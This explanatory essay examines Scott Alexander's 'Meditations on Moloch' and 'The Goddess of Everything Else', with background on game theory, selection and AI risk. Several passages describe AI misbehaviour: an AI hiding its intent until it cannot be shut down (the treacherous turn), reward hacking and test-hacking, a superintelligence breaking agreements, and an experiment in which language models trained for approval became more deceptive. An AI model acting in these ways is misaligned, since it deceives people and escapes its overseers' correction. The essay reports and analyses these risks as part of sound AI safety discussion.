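# Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex fiction on values, optimization and Moloch, 2013 to 2016

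## The blog, its readers and the ideas behind the texts

Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist who works in the San Francisco Bay Area, wrote the blog Slate Star Codex from February 2013 to June 2020 under the pen name Scott Alexander. Most posts were essays on science, medicine, politics and philosophy, but he also published short stories. Three of his texts from 2014 and 2015 deal with what competition and single-minded goals do to the things people value. In the essay "Meditations on Moloch" (30 July 2014), he argues that competition can force people to give up what all of them care about. In the comic story "Universal Love, Said the Cactus Person" (21 April 2015), a man asks the beings he meets on a drug trip to factor a large number. "The Goddess of Everything Else" (17 August 2015) is a creation myth in which ruthless competition eventually produces cooperation and art.

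The first Slate Star Codex post went up on 12 February 2013, according to the EA Forum's reference page *Scott Alexander*. In *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, Alexander traces the blog to "the rationalist community", a mostly online subculture whose members try to tell truth from falsehood using tools from probability theory, cognitive science and AI. Sheon Han, in *Rat Traps*, an essay on rationalist writing, traces the scene to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, now the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor there, started the forum LessWrong in 2009, and within a few years Alexander and other leading LessWrong writers had their own blogs. In June 2020 Alexander took Slate Star Codex down, saying that a New York Times reporter planned to print his full name. The posts came back within weeks, and in January 2021 he started a successor, Astral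 Codex Ten.

In The New Yorker, Lewis-Kraus (2020) put fiction first in a list of what the blog's several million words contained. That order is a little misleading, since nearly all of the 171 posts Bensinger (2015) chose for new readers in *The Library of Scott Alexandria* were essays. The selection included "Meditations on Moloch" and a few fables, such as "The Blue-Minimizing Robot", a parable about whether a simple machine has goals. A reader who asked below the guide for a list of Alexander's short stories got a link to a page with some of them and a suggestion to try the blog's "fiction" tag.

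Those who have judged the fiction have mostly liked it. Lewis-Kraus called it "delightfully weird". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Unsong of unsongs*, praised Alexander's serial novel *Unsong* for building a universe that runs on wordplay, where masters fight by rearranging letters in the sky, and read it as an attempt to imagine a world with laws but without mathematics. In May 2025 Synthesized Sunsets, a magazine about speculative fiction, published Kevin Kodama's essay "The Most Underrated Speculative Fiction Writer of the 2010s is... Scott Alexander?" The title praises Alexander, but "underrated" also implies that he had received little attention within the genre. The essayist Gwern Branwen lists Kodama's essay in a *‘Sci-Fi’ directory*, near Alexander's "The Whispering Earring" (2012) and "Sort By Controversial" (2018). Alexander also has hostile readers, but they object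 to his essays. The blogger behind *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024) considers their air of intellectual seriousness a thin façade over far-right ideas.

### How many people read it

The best audience figure from around the time of these texts comes from Alexander's January 2017 reader survey, which about 5,500 people answered. *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (Alexander, 2017) gives their average age as 30.6. The blog then had about 750 posts. It had at least that many readers, since the survey count leaves out those who skipped the long questionnaire. *2014 Survey Results* records 1,503 respondents to that year's survey of LessWrong, a related site that shared some of the blog's readers. The January 2020 Slate Star Codex survey drew 8,043 people, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's (2020) recording of the post.

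The closest guide to page views is a forecast in *2020 Predictions*, where Alexander gave a planned post, "Studies On Slack", a 10 percent chance of reaching 40,000 views if he published it, and gave another post a 50 percent chance. So 40,000 was probably a good result for a single post even in 2020, and the 2015 stories may well have had fewer readers.

The number and tone of comments under a story are poor evidence of what most readers thought of it, because few readers commented often and those who did differed politically from those who never did. Of the 5,335 people whose answers Alexander could use in the 2017 survey, 54 said they commented about once a week and 45 many times a week, together less than 2 percent. The post announcing the results still drew 697 comments. On a political scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), readers who never commented averaged 4.5 and the most frequent commenters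 6.3.

We can't tell from these numbers whether Alexander changed anyone's mind. People who had read the blog for more than two years were slightly further right (4.7) than people who had read it for less than a year (about 4.3). Alexander guessed that he had picked up extra conservatives in the period when he wrote more about the far right, though reading the blog could also have moved people rightward. Any agreement between Alexander and his readers is similarly hard to attribute to the blog, because people choose blogs they already agree with. The survey also asked how much superintelligent AI worried readers, and the first commenter under the results was surprised at how "middling" the answers were. That hardly suggests that Alexander had won his readers over, though it is only one person's reading of a chart.

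A 2017 survey of effective altruists, people who try to do good using evidence and calculation, comes closer to measuring influence, because Rethink Charity asked them how they had first heard of the movement. Slate Star Codex was the fourth most common answer, just above the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. This is evidence that the blog introduced people to the movement, which is a weaker influence than persuading them, and it concerns the whole blog rather than any one story.

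Han suggests that readers stop noticing a truth repeated in the same words, and that such writing might work by giving it a fresh form so they notice it again. Han credits part of the blog's early success to its style. The theory would suit a myth about competition better than a statistical essay, but it is a critic's impression, and nobody has tested it on these texts.

### Ideas the texts take for granted

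Alexander wrote for people who already knew some evolutionary biology, some game theory and the main arguments about advanced AI.

Evolution by natural selection needs individuals that differ, offspring that inherit the differences, and differences that affect how many offspring survive. The process involves no plan or wish, but its results look designed because small advantages compound. If one variant leaves 1 percent more offspring per generation than its rival, then, leaving luck aside, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.01 to the power 1,000, or about 21,000, over 1,000 generations. A variant that began as one individual in ten thousand would then make up roughly two thirds of the population. Optimization pressure is a push of this kind towards whatever scores best on one measure, whether it comes from selection or from deliberate design. Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays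 in 2007 on how alien such a process is to human purposes. Alexander's own example, from 2015, was heroin. "Pity poor evolution," he wrote, figuratively. Brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years without any defence against the pure drug, because until very recently no animal could make it.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of how sensible choices can lead to a bad result. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without a binding agreement. In each cell below, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

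| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. You get more by defecting either way, but the other player can reason identically, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The exact numbers don't matter as long as the payoff for defecting alone, called the temptation (5), is highest, followed by the payoffs for mutual cooperation (3), mutual defection (1) and cooperating alone (0). Two defectors are in a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by switching alone. Bensinger summed up Alexander's earlier introduction to the subject for LessWrong as explaining why such equilibria are "sometimes bad for everyone".

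He followed it with a piece on how societies and evolution get out of the dilemma. The best-known way out is repetition. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − *p*) on average. Defecting at once brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more, so two players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation out of self-interest. This is harder with thousands of players, because a threat to stop cooperating punishes everyone, not only the cheat. A multipolar trap is a dilemma of this kind with many players, in which each competitor gains by giving up something they all value, and all end up worse off. The main dispute about "Meditations on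 Moloch" is how often real life is like this and how often it is more like the repeated game.

The remaining ideas concern minds that did not exist when Alexander wrote. In *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander (2016) defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human. He based his explanations loosely on *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the word for an intellect far better than people in practically every field. A chess program does not qualify, however strong it is. Bostrom also named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so that a brilliant machine could in principle care only about making paperclips. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones engineers will actually produce, so predicting disaster requires a further argument that good goals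 are hard to build in. Some philosophers hold that anyone who truly grasps a moral truth must be moved by it, which gives them a reason to reject the thesis.

Emulated humans are human minds run as software. In the usual scheme, engineers scan a brain in enough detail to model its cells and their connections. Hanson has written about the economics since the 1990s. If copying a skilled mind costs little more than the hardware it runs on, employers keep adding copies as long as the wage is above that cost, and wages fall towards the price of computers and electricity. Owners could also edit the copies, and an owner who removed whatever did not help with the work could undersell one who left it in. This would be value erosion, the gradual loss of things people care about because keeping them puts people at a competitive disadvantage. Hanson is less gloomy about this future than most people who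 borrow the scenario, and thinks such minds could find their lives worth living.

### What Alexander believed about AI

In his non-fiction of the same years, Alexander argued for these dangers without invoking gods, and he gave probabilities. His 2015 case for AI safety research had five steps. He argued that humanity, if it survives, will eventually build human-level AI; that progress will then continue to AI far above human level; that such AI will eventually be so powerful that our existence depends on its goals matching ours; that useful research on the problem is possible now; and that we should therefore do it now. He was more than 95 percent confident in each of the first three steps and about 50 percent confident in each of the last two. He did not multiply these figures, but doing so gives the whole argument a probability between a fifth and a quarter.

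His commenters mostly accepted the first three steps and attacked the rest. They compared early safety work to asking Alan Turing to prevent computer hacking in 1945, when he might have advised locking the punch cards in a box. Alexander replied that some problems affect whole classes of minds, regardless of engineering details. One is wireheading, in which a system built to maximize a reward signal learns to seize the signal itself. He recalled hearing of a program, evolved in simulation, that had hacked the test that graded it and given itself an enormous score, though he could not find the source. Another problem is that a machine may follow an order literally and miss its point. He granted that an advanced AI might understand perfectly well what we meant, but its designers would still have to give it the goal of acting on that understanding.

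The reply depends on future AI sharing these features. Alexander said he would be extraordinarily surprised if it used neither reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, nor formal mathematical decision-making. He was right about reinforcement learning, since the leading laboratories now train their models partly this way.

Alexander also argued against waiting to fix problems as they appear, using an idea Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". While people can still switch it off, a machine whose only goal is to end cancer would do best to develop medicines, which would please everyone. Once people can no longer switch it off, it could end cancer faster by killing everyone who might get the disease. Tests run before that point would not reveal the change in behavior.

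In the FAQ, Alexander used an invented scale of intelligence to work out how much warning people would get. If a "village idiot" scores 60 and Einstein 200, computers gaining two points a year would take 70 years to get from one to the other. He thought the evolutionary record suggested a different spacing, with the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100, because the brain changed far less between chimpanzees and humans than between early mammals and chimpanzees. At the same speed, computers would close that gap in five years.

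For an even faster rise, Alexander imagined an AI that makes a breakthrough in AI research every nine days and speeds itself up by about a tenth each time. The waits shrink from 9 days to 8.1, then 7.3, and so on, and never total more than 90 days. This is why his example goes from one breakthrough every nine days in early January to one every second by the end of March. The result depends on the waits continuing to shrink by a tenth. If each discovery is harder than the last by the same proportion, the waits stay at nine days and there is no explosion. Alexander presented the calculation as one possibility among several and wrote that nobody could be sure of it. Parts of the FAQ are out of date, including his remark that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test, which stopped being true years ago.

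Near the end of this argument, he asks whether careful people could lock a superintelligence in a cave with no internet connection. He answers that it might then be safe but would definitely be useless, since the reason to build one is to use what it produces. If it designed a cancer cure, for example, that cure would go into millions of bodies. He adds that while the careful team kept theirs in the cave, a second team, and then a third, would build their own.

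## How competition destroys values in "Meditations on Moloch"

"Meditations on Moloch" takes its question from the second part of Allen Ginsberg's "Howl": if everybody hates the present system, who keeps it going? Ginsberg's answer is Moloch, the ancient god to whom parents sacrificed their children. Alexander adds that nobody literally believes a demon is behind the system. He likes the figure because talking about society as if it had a will makes it easier to notice that it has none. People follow their own incentives and together produce a result none of them chose.

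"Meditations on Moloch" describes people, firms or animals that can get more of what they are competing for by giving up something else they value. Those that make the trade prosper, and those that refuse die out, go bankrupt or give in. Once every remaining competitor has made the trade, their relative standing is about what it was before, but the thing they gave up is gone. The process repeats when another opportunity of this kind arises.

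Alexander's clearest case is an island that can feed 10,000 rats, some of which make art. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Alexander gives no growth rates, but as an invented example, if the sect starts at 1 percent of the population and leaves 10 percent more surviving young per generation than the artists, non-artists pass half the population at generation 49 and 99 percent at generation 97. The island still has 10,000 hungry rats, but art soon disappears. This result assumes that making art only reduces a rat's number of surviving young, and that the artists can't punish or keep out the sect.

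### The fourteen examples

Ten of the essay's examples involve intense competition: the rats, the prisoner's dilemma, an auction in which people end up paying ten dollars for one dollar, fish farms that pollute a shared lake, sweatshops, families who need two incomes, the spread of agriculture, arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes and regulations to attract business. The two-income family shows all four steps. Parents take second jobs to outbid other parents for houses in good school districts. Once everyone does this, each family gets the house it would have had anyway and spends less time with its children.

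In the other four examples, something, usually social stigma, limits competition. Conditions don't keep getting worse, but nobody can fix an obvious waste. Employers keep hiring by college name, scientific journals keep weak statistical standards because no single journal gains by tightening them, and officials who attack corporate subsidies risk losing donors. Only 9 percent of Americans liked Congress when Alexander was writing, but 62 percent of those who knew their own representative approved of them.

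The ten traps are less alike than the essay suggests. In a point-by-point reply published on the blog Nintil at the end of 2015, Artir asks what value anyone sacrifices in the prisoner's dilemma or the dollar auction. The players only lose money. Artir adds that cancer cells have no incentives to respond to. Only some of the ten, such as the rats, the two-income families and the arms races, are clear cases of value erosion.

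### How often people can escape

Artir's main complaint is that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, when kindness would win if they were only 95 percent selfish. The fish farm example is a way to check this. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's pollution costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none of them earns anything. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700, but an owner who then switches it off earns $999 and leaves the others with $699.

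An owner who values a neighbour's dollar at five cents would still switch the filter off. Running it costs the owner $299 on balance and saves the other 999 farms a dollar each, which the owner values at about $50. The owner would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents, six times as much, for the filter to be worth running.

Artir's answer on Nintil is better and requires no kindness. The owners sign a contract that takes effect only if all thousand sign, and a court fines anyone who breaks it. An owner who refuses to sign gets nothing instead of $700. One stubborn owner could still demand a payment from the rest, and Artir leaves that dispute to the court. Alexander would call this coordination, since he defines the working parts of government as agreements plus a way of enforcing them. So the two mostly agree about the lake, but they disagree about how often a workable enforcer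 exists. Alexander has a point here, because no court could fine the United States or the Soviet Union for building missiles.

The evidence for real races to the bottom is mixed. Artir cites research that found no such race in air pollution or environmental certification, and some evidence of one in employment protection. Artir also concedes that education, where students pay for degrees largely to impress employers, is about as bad as Alexander thinks. But Artir objects that the sweatshop example would need perfect competition, which does not exist. Alexander partly anticipates this objection, since much of the essay explains why life is not yet as bad as his argument predicts.

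### What holds competition back

Alexander lists four restraints on competition's destruction of values. When resources are plentiful, competitors can keep habits that don't help them win. The first animals to find a dead whale on the sea floor, for example, feed well until others multiply and crowd in. Physical limits are a second restraint. A slave owner who withholds food and sleep gets less work, so he has reason to stop short of the worst imaginable cruelty. Firms and politicians also have to please customers, workers and voters. If a coffee plantation in Ethiopia lets its coffee or wages get too bad, Americans will stop buying its coffee or Ethiopians will stop working there. Finally, people can coordinate through governments and guilds, or just by shunning cheats.

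Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints on competition. Stimulants, tracking devices and eventually robots push back the physical limits. Emulated humans (minds run as software) could copy themselves fast enough to use up any spare resources. A robot coffee picker would leave the Ethiopians without labour to sell or money to spend, so the plantation would have no reason to please them. Better propaganda would let politicians win votes without serving voters. Technology helps people organize, but it also creates untraceable markets that no government can police. Nobody could force a superintelligence to keep an agreement if it held more than half of all power.

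Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted in a post called *Moloch* that the third restraint must fail. He distinguishes "or" competitions, which a competitor can win by excelling on one measure, from "and" competitions, which require a minimum on several. If voters reward the sum of a candidate's looks and policies, a handsome candidate can abandon good policies. If they reject anyone who falls below a minimum on either, he can weaken his policies only down to that minimum. Armstrong also discusses Alexander's example of a pesticide that raises coffee yields and secretly makes customers sick, arguing that technology makes such secrets harder to keep and that "Our food is harming us!" is an easy story to publicize.

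Both points limit the argument without refuting it. A minimum protects only what customers or voters insist on and can observe. Alexander's list of what a plantation might sacrifice includes a rare bird's habitat and the burial ground of a tribe that neither works there nor buys the coffee. Better information would protect these places only if enough customers cared about them.

### Two endings and a Gardener

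Alexander thinks history will end in one of two ways if nothing changes. In the first, which Yudkowsky fears, a superintelligence maximizes something arbitrary, such as paperclips, and destroys everything else to do it. In the second, Hanson's emulated humans compete with one another and edit out art, love and curiosity to keep up. If consciousness also took resources to run, they would eventually delete that too. Bostrom calls the result a "Disneyland with no children", an economy of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

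The essay calls the paperclip machine "the ultimate trap", but a multipolar trap needs several competitors and this ending has only one. In both endings, optimization pressure acts on a measure that leaves out human values. Nobody knows whether consciousness would make a digital worker less efficient, so the second ending also depends on a guess. *Moloch* describes a milder version, in which people build unconscious workers from parts of emulated minds, without harming anyone, and live off the proceeds as owners. Armstrong thinks a little coordination could turn some of the nightmares into this milder version.

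Alexander develops his own remedy by arguing with neoreactionaries, a circle of bloggers who reject democracy and equality in favour of hierarchy. The philosopher Nick Land argued that societies must obey "Gnon", his name for the laws of nature, or decline. Alexander replies that obeying these processes would not protect people, who would be replaced as soon as something more competitive came along. In his view, Land missed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that great intelligence can go with almost any goal. Alexander is much more sympathetic to "Capturing Gnon", an essay by the neoreactionary Warg Franklin, who wanted a strong ruler to wall off a society and subordinate markets, war, evolution and the spread of ideas to human ends. But he thinks the wall would fail, because rivals outside it would keep developing weapons and machines that the walled society would have to match or fall.

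This also answers an objection to an earlier passage, where Alexander calls a monarch "an unincentivized incentivizer" who has already won every competition. Readers pointed out that real monarchs depend on generals and officials and must keep fending off usurpers. Nintil adds that kings compete with other kings, for instance by cutting taxes to attract capital. The objection is right about every monarch in history, and Alexander concedes the part about foreign rivals when he attacks the idea of a walled society. He concludes that only a ruler with no rivals anywhere would be enough.

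The Gardener is such a ruler, a superintelligence that permanently suppresses competition and protects human values, which the essay represents as the god Elua. Alexander thought that machines able to design smarter machines would improve so fast that one would get far ahead of everyone else. He wrote that "we would be super-doomed" if several reached that level at the same time.

The remedy therefore requires one system to pull far ahead and to have the right values. So far no system has pulled far ahead. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights are some months behind. AI does a growing share of the laboratories' research, so one of them could still break away, but at present the situation looks more like the essay's bad case than its good one. It may be less hopeless than Alexander thought, because three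 or four laboratories can watch one another and retaliate, which makes cooperation easier than it is among a thousand fish farms.

The second condition is harder to recover from if it fails. Alexander describes politics as a trade-off between tyranny and failures of coordination. With full central control "you risk Stalin", and with none, people fall into every trap. The Gardener would have full central control. Alexander's example of an absolute ruler with bad judgment is the emperor Caligula. Caligula's guards eventually killed him, but nobody could remove a Gardener with slightly wrong values. Artir would rather have many overlapping institutions and some altruism, and thinks this is easier to achieve than building a kind superintelligence. But Artir has no solution for emulated humans or a hostile superintelligence, the two cases that led Alexander to want a Gardener.

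### Moloch as a research term

Readers have credited the essay with showing them that much of what is wrong with the world is nobody's fault. Others complained that it left out the relevant economics, including pollution taxes and tradable rights, and so made old problems look new and hopeless. Alexander answered some of his critics in a follow-up, "Misperceptions on Moloch". Armstrong called the essay one of the most beautiful and disturbing looks at the future he had seen, and suggested a research project on it called "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors". A catalogue hosted by Harvard University describes *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) as "part sociological work, part neoreligious manifesto".

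The most direct later use is an experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions for each item, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, chose between them. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to write more like the majority's choice. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the resulting texts for false or harmful content.

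The abstract reports 6.3 percent more sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from comparisons between the trained Llama model and its untrained version, not from a count of sales. The trained model won 56.3 percent of them, where an even match would be 50 percent. The two figures also come from different training methods. The table gives the results for text feedback only.

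| Market and model | Win rate above 50%, in points | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing was from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, it flagged between 1.76 and 2.54 percent as misleading, so a rise of that size could be noise. The social media result for Qwen is much stronger, since false content nearly tripled. In one case, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the news article gave at least 78. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate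 under the same training.

El and Zou used five measures of harm, which also included populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and found increases in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. They then repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Populism and misleading sales pitches rose again on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The trained Llama model was also more persuasive to real people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

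The experiment supports one step of Alexander's argument: competitors can give up honesty for more approval, even when nobody asks for lies and the instructions call for truthfulness. It does not test the step in which dishonest competitors drive out honest ones, because each model trained on its own drafts and no firm went bankrupt. The audience also had no way to check claims against the facts, a problem Armstrong thought better information would cure. El and Zou similarly note that real users may know better and punish fabrication. OpenAI's systems blocked them from fine-tuning one of its models on election material, but they met no such barrier for sales or social media.

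### When institutions no longer need people

Alexander's Ethiopian coffee workers lose their protection when a robot makes them unnecessary. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend that reasoning to whole societies, without assuming a sudden leap in AI or a machine that plots against anyone. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because those institutions can't run without people. Wages make up about 60 percent of American output and consumer spending about 70 percent. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs obedient guards.

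If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. This is the displacement step of Alexander's argument. The closest existing parallel is a state that lives on oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore them. The comparison is suggestive, but oil states still need human police and administrators, so we can't infer from them what would happen if a government needed nobody.

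Artir had suggested that the owners of the robots could give away a small part of their wealth, or that governments could tax them and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that people would then depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes, and that an automated police force could prevent the protests with which citizens have defended such payments in the past. The Gardener raises the same problem. Because it needs no supporters, it is free of the incentives that make ordinary monarchs compete, but also of those that make them look after anybody, so how it treats people depends entirely on its values.

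*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI while politicians still need their votes. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Tobacco companies eventually lost many of those fights, but smokers and their families could still vote throughout.

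## How competition produces values in "The Goddess of Everything Else"

"Meditations on Moloch" is about what competition takes away. In *The Goddess of Everything Else* (Alexander, 2015), published a year later, competition gives rise to bodies, families, science and art. Alexander begins by reversing Tolkien's idea that evil cannot make anything and only spoils what good has made. In this story, evil makes everything, and good can only twist it to other purposes.

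The Goddess of Cancer, who has the claws of a crab, fills the swamps with single-celled creatures that fight and eat one another. Her only command to them is "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER." Her sister, the Goddess of Everything Else, wears peacock feathers and speaks in long, rhythmic lines close to verse. She shows the creatures oak trees, tigers and dolphins. They long for what they see, but tell her that they belong to Cancer and her words can't move them.

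The Goddess of Everything Else offers the cells a better way to carry out Cancer's command, rather than asking them to disobey it. The cells join together, one becoming an eye and another a neuron, and the bodies they form fly to new islands and soon outnumber the cells that stayed in the swamp. Then Cancer comes back and attacks the new arrangement, and the pattern repeats on a larger scale.

| What exists | Cancer's left hand | Cancer's right hand | What her sister offers next |
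|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | Cells grow into tumours | Animals kill one another and whole species die out | Packs, hives, families and villages |
| Packs, hives and tribes | Members steal, or take food and give nothing back | Tribes go to war, and the winners enslave the losers and absorb them | Trade, religion, science and art |
| Civilizations | Riots, pogroms, coups and civil wars | Nuclear war | Freedom from Cancer's command |

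Her left hand sets members against their own group, and her right hand sets groups against each other. The two interfere with each other, because a tribe whose members rob one another will probably lose a war to a tribe whose members don't.

### Selection within groups and between them

Biologists call this multilevel selection, in which selection acts on both individuals within groups and whole groups. An invented example shows how the two can have opposite effects. Two groups have 100 members each, with 80 cooperators in group A and 20 in group B. Everyone benefits from living among cooperators, so each member leaves 1 + 2*p* offspring, where *p* is the group's share of cooperators. Cooperating reduces a member's own offspring by 0.2.

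| | Cooperators before | Cooperators' offspring | Defectors' offspring | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 80 × 2.4 = 192 | 20 × 2.6 = 52 | 78.7% |
| Group B | 20% | 20 × 1.2 = 24 | 80 × 1.4 = 112 | 17.6% |
| Both | 50% | 216 | 164 | 56.8% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because group A produces 244 offspring and group B only 136. Group A's faster growth adds 8.5 percentage points to the overall share, and defection within the groups subtracts 1.7.

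The gain doesn't last if the groups stay separate. The cooperators' share peaks at about 70 percent after five generations. By then nearly everyone belongs to group A, so its faster growth can barely raise the overall share, while defectors keep spreading inside it. After sixteen generations cooperators are a minority. Breaking up the groups and forming new ones can restart the gain, but only if cooperators mostly end up with other cooperators. If the two groups had started with 55 and 45 cooperators, the overall share would have fallen to 47.6 percent in the first generation. The alternative to regrouping is to stop defectors from profiting inside the group.

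Bodies are good at limiting competition among their cells, and Alexander lists some of their methods in *Studies On Slack* (2020). All of a body's cells start with the same genome, which leaves them little to compete over. Cells that begin to malfunction destroy themselves, the immune system kills others, and most cell lines can divide only a limited number of times. An article from Oxford University Press (2018) describes another safeguard, which the biologist Leo Buss pointed to. Many animals set aside a small group of cells to produce eggs and sperm, so a skin cell that multiplies at the body's expense can't pass its genes to the next generation.

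That safeguard is also a reason to doubt that tumours and thieves are the same kind of problem. The defectors in the invented example leave descendants forever, but a tumour normally dies with its host. *Cancer and the Levels of Selection* reports that biologists disagree about this. Andy Gardner, and separately Max Shpak and Jie Lu, deny that cancer is a true case of multilevel selection or that cancer cells are "cheats". If they are right, the first row of the story's pattern is only an analogy for the other two. The practical difference is large, because a body needs to restrain its cells for one lifetime, while a tribe or a country has to restrain its members for as long as it exists.

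In *Studies On Slack*, Alexander also explains that Cancer stands for competition within a group and her sister, the Goddess of Everything Else, for competition between groups. The story is less tidy and darker, because Cancer's right hand starts the wars between groups and the Goddess of Everything Else gets her results partly from those wars.

He is also more careful in 2020 about when cooperation wins. A group needs shared rules and a way to punish members who break them, as when a country jails thieves or a company fires people who don't work. It does best when the rules can evolve. Foxes have no such rules, so they breed until they run out of rabbits and starve. Alexander also imagines a planet where a solar flare occasionally kills every animal without a magnetic shield. A shield raises an animal's food needs by only 1 percent, but that is enough for the unshielded animals to crowd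 out the others between flares, and the next flare kills nearly everything.

His one laboratory example is weaker than he makes it sound. He writes that when researchers rewarded groups of insects that kept their numbers low, the insects responded by eating one another's young. In the original experiment, which Michael Wade published in 1976, selection between groups did change the flour beetles, but the populations limited their numbers in several ways, including cannibalism.

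In the myth, creatures cooperate as soon as the Goddess of Everything Else speaks, and their cooperation survives whatever the Goddess of Cancer does next. Real groups often fail, and selection between them works because other groups replace the ones that fail. This becomes less reliable as groups get larger. Billions of bodies have tested the defences against cancer, but there are only about two hundred countries, and they share one planet. Alexander has the builders and artists recover from a nuclear war, but nothing earlier in the story supports the hope that such a war would be mild enough to allow this.

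### Why cooperation would lead to love

So far this explains why creatures work together, but not why they would care about one another. Alexander lists three related posts under the story's title and singles out one, Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), a dialogue about how a process without love produced minds that can love.

Yudkowsky answers that mothers love their children because children share their mothers' genes. The love is still real, since a mother doesn't calculate her genetic advantage and can love an adopted child. Friendship between unrelated people grew out of repeated dealings in which both sides gained by cooperating. People also try to tell true friends from fair-weather ones and prefer the true ones, so a loyal person ends up with stronger allies than someone who pretends. Once people could argue about what they should do, they could extend rules such as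 "do not hurt people" far beyond their own tribe, as Gandhi did. Evolution's single criterion, he writes, "shattered into a thousand values".

A commenter called Nita made a similar point under *The Goddess of Everything Else*: creatures that cooperate only to survive cooperate badly, so the need to cooperate produces justice, courage, kindness and honesty. This is the best account of how competition could produce values and not just larger armies. It depends on people being able to see through pretence, because otherwise someone who convincingly fakes these virtues wins the same allies while giving up less.

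Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a shadowy figure guided evolution towards love, because that figure's own liking for love would have had to come from somewhere. Alexander's story has such a figure, and even its amoebas sigh over flowers. Most readers took the goddesses as personifications, so the story doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, but it does make the outcome look intended. JenniferRM, another commenter, read the story as claiming that utopia had always been part of the "game theory of the universe", and recalled Yudkowsky's warning against planning as if the universe were fair.

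Yudkowsky's dialogue also gives a reason to doubt that such processes tend towards good. People admire what evolution produced because evolution also produced their standards. Creatures with a different history would be just as pleased with a different result, so our approval is weak evidence. Two commenters objected to the goddess's name because everything other than ruthless replication includes a universe of paperclips. The parts of a paperclip-making machine could also cooperate very well with each other.

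The pattern could also continue less cheerfully. Mengsk, a commenter who liked the story until it turned from natural history to prophecy, pointed out that each step makes individuals more like cells in a body. Cells have no projects of their own, and the immune system kills those that differ too much. If that trend continues far enough, it leads to something like the Borg, the hive-minded cyborgs of *Star Trek*. Others answered that large societies still contain individuals, and that people in huge organizations make art in their spare time. They have been right so far, but the story's prophecy is of billions of beings, "every one different", and nothing in the earlier steps pushes towards that.

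### Freedom from competition

In the final scene, the Goddess of Everything Else shows some children a galaxy full of conscious beings who have escaped Darwinian limits. The people answer, as the amoebas did, that they belong to Cancer. This time she laughs and tells them that is no longer true. Over the ages she has chiselled away the nature Cancer gave them until none of it is left, and they are free to go and "do everything else".

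Every earlier step works because cooperating helps win contests. At this step the contests are over, and Alexander doesn't explain how they could end. Cooperating to win a war does not remove the wish to win wars. The logic of two levels is also harder to apply here, because a civilization without rivals can't be defeated from outside when cheats prosper within it.

Commenters soon continued the story. In Nate Gabriel's continuation, Cancer repeats her four words to the people of the utopia. Most ignore her, but one defector gains an advantage and makes copies of itself, and the copies discard whatever slows them down. Robert Liguori replied with a sequel in which everyone else asks the defector whether it is stronger than all of them combined. This threat would work if the others noticed in time and acted together, which means that somebody would still have to enforce rules.

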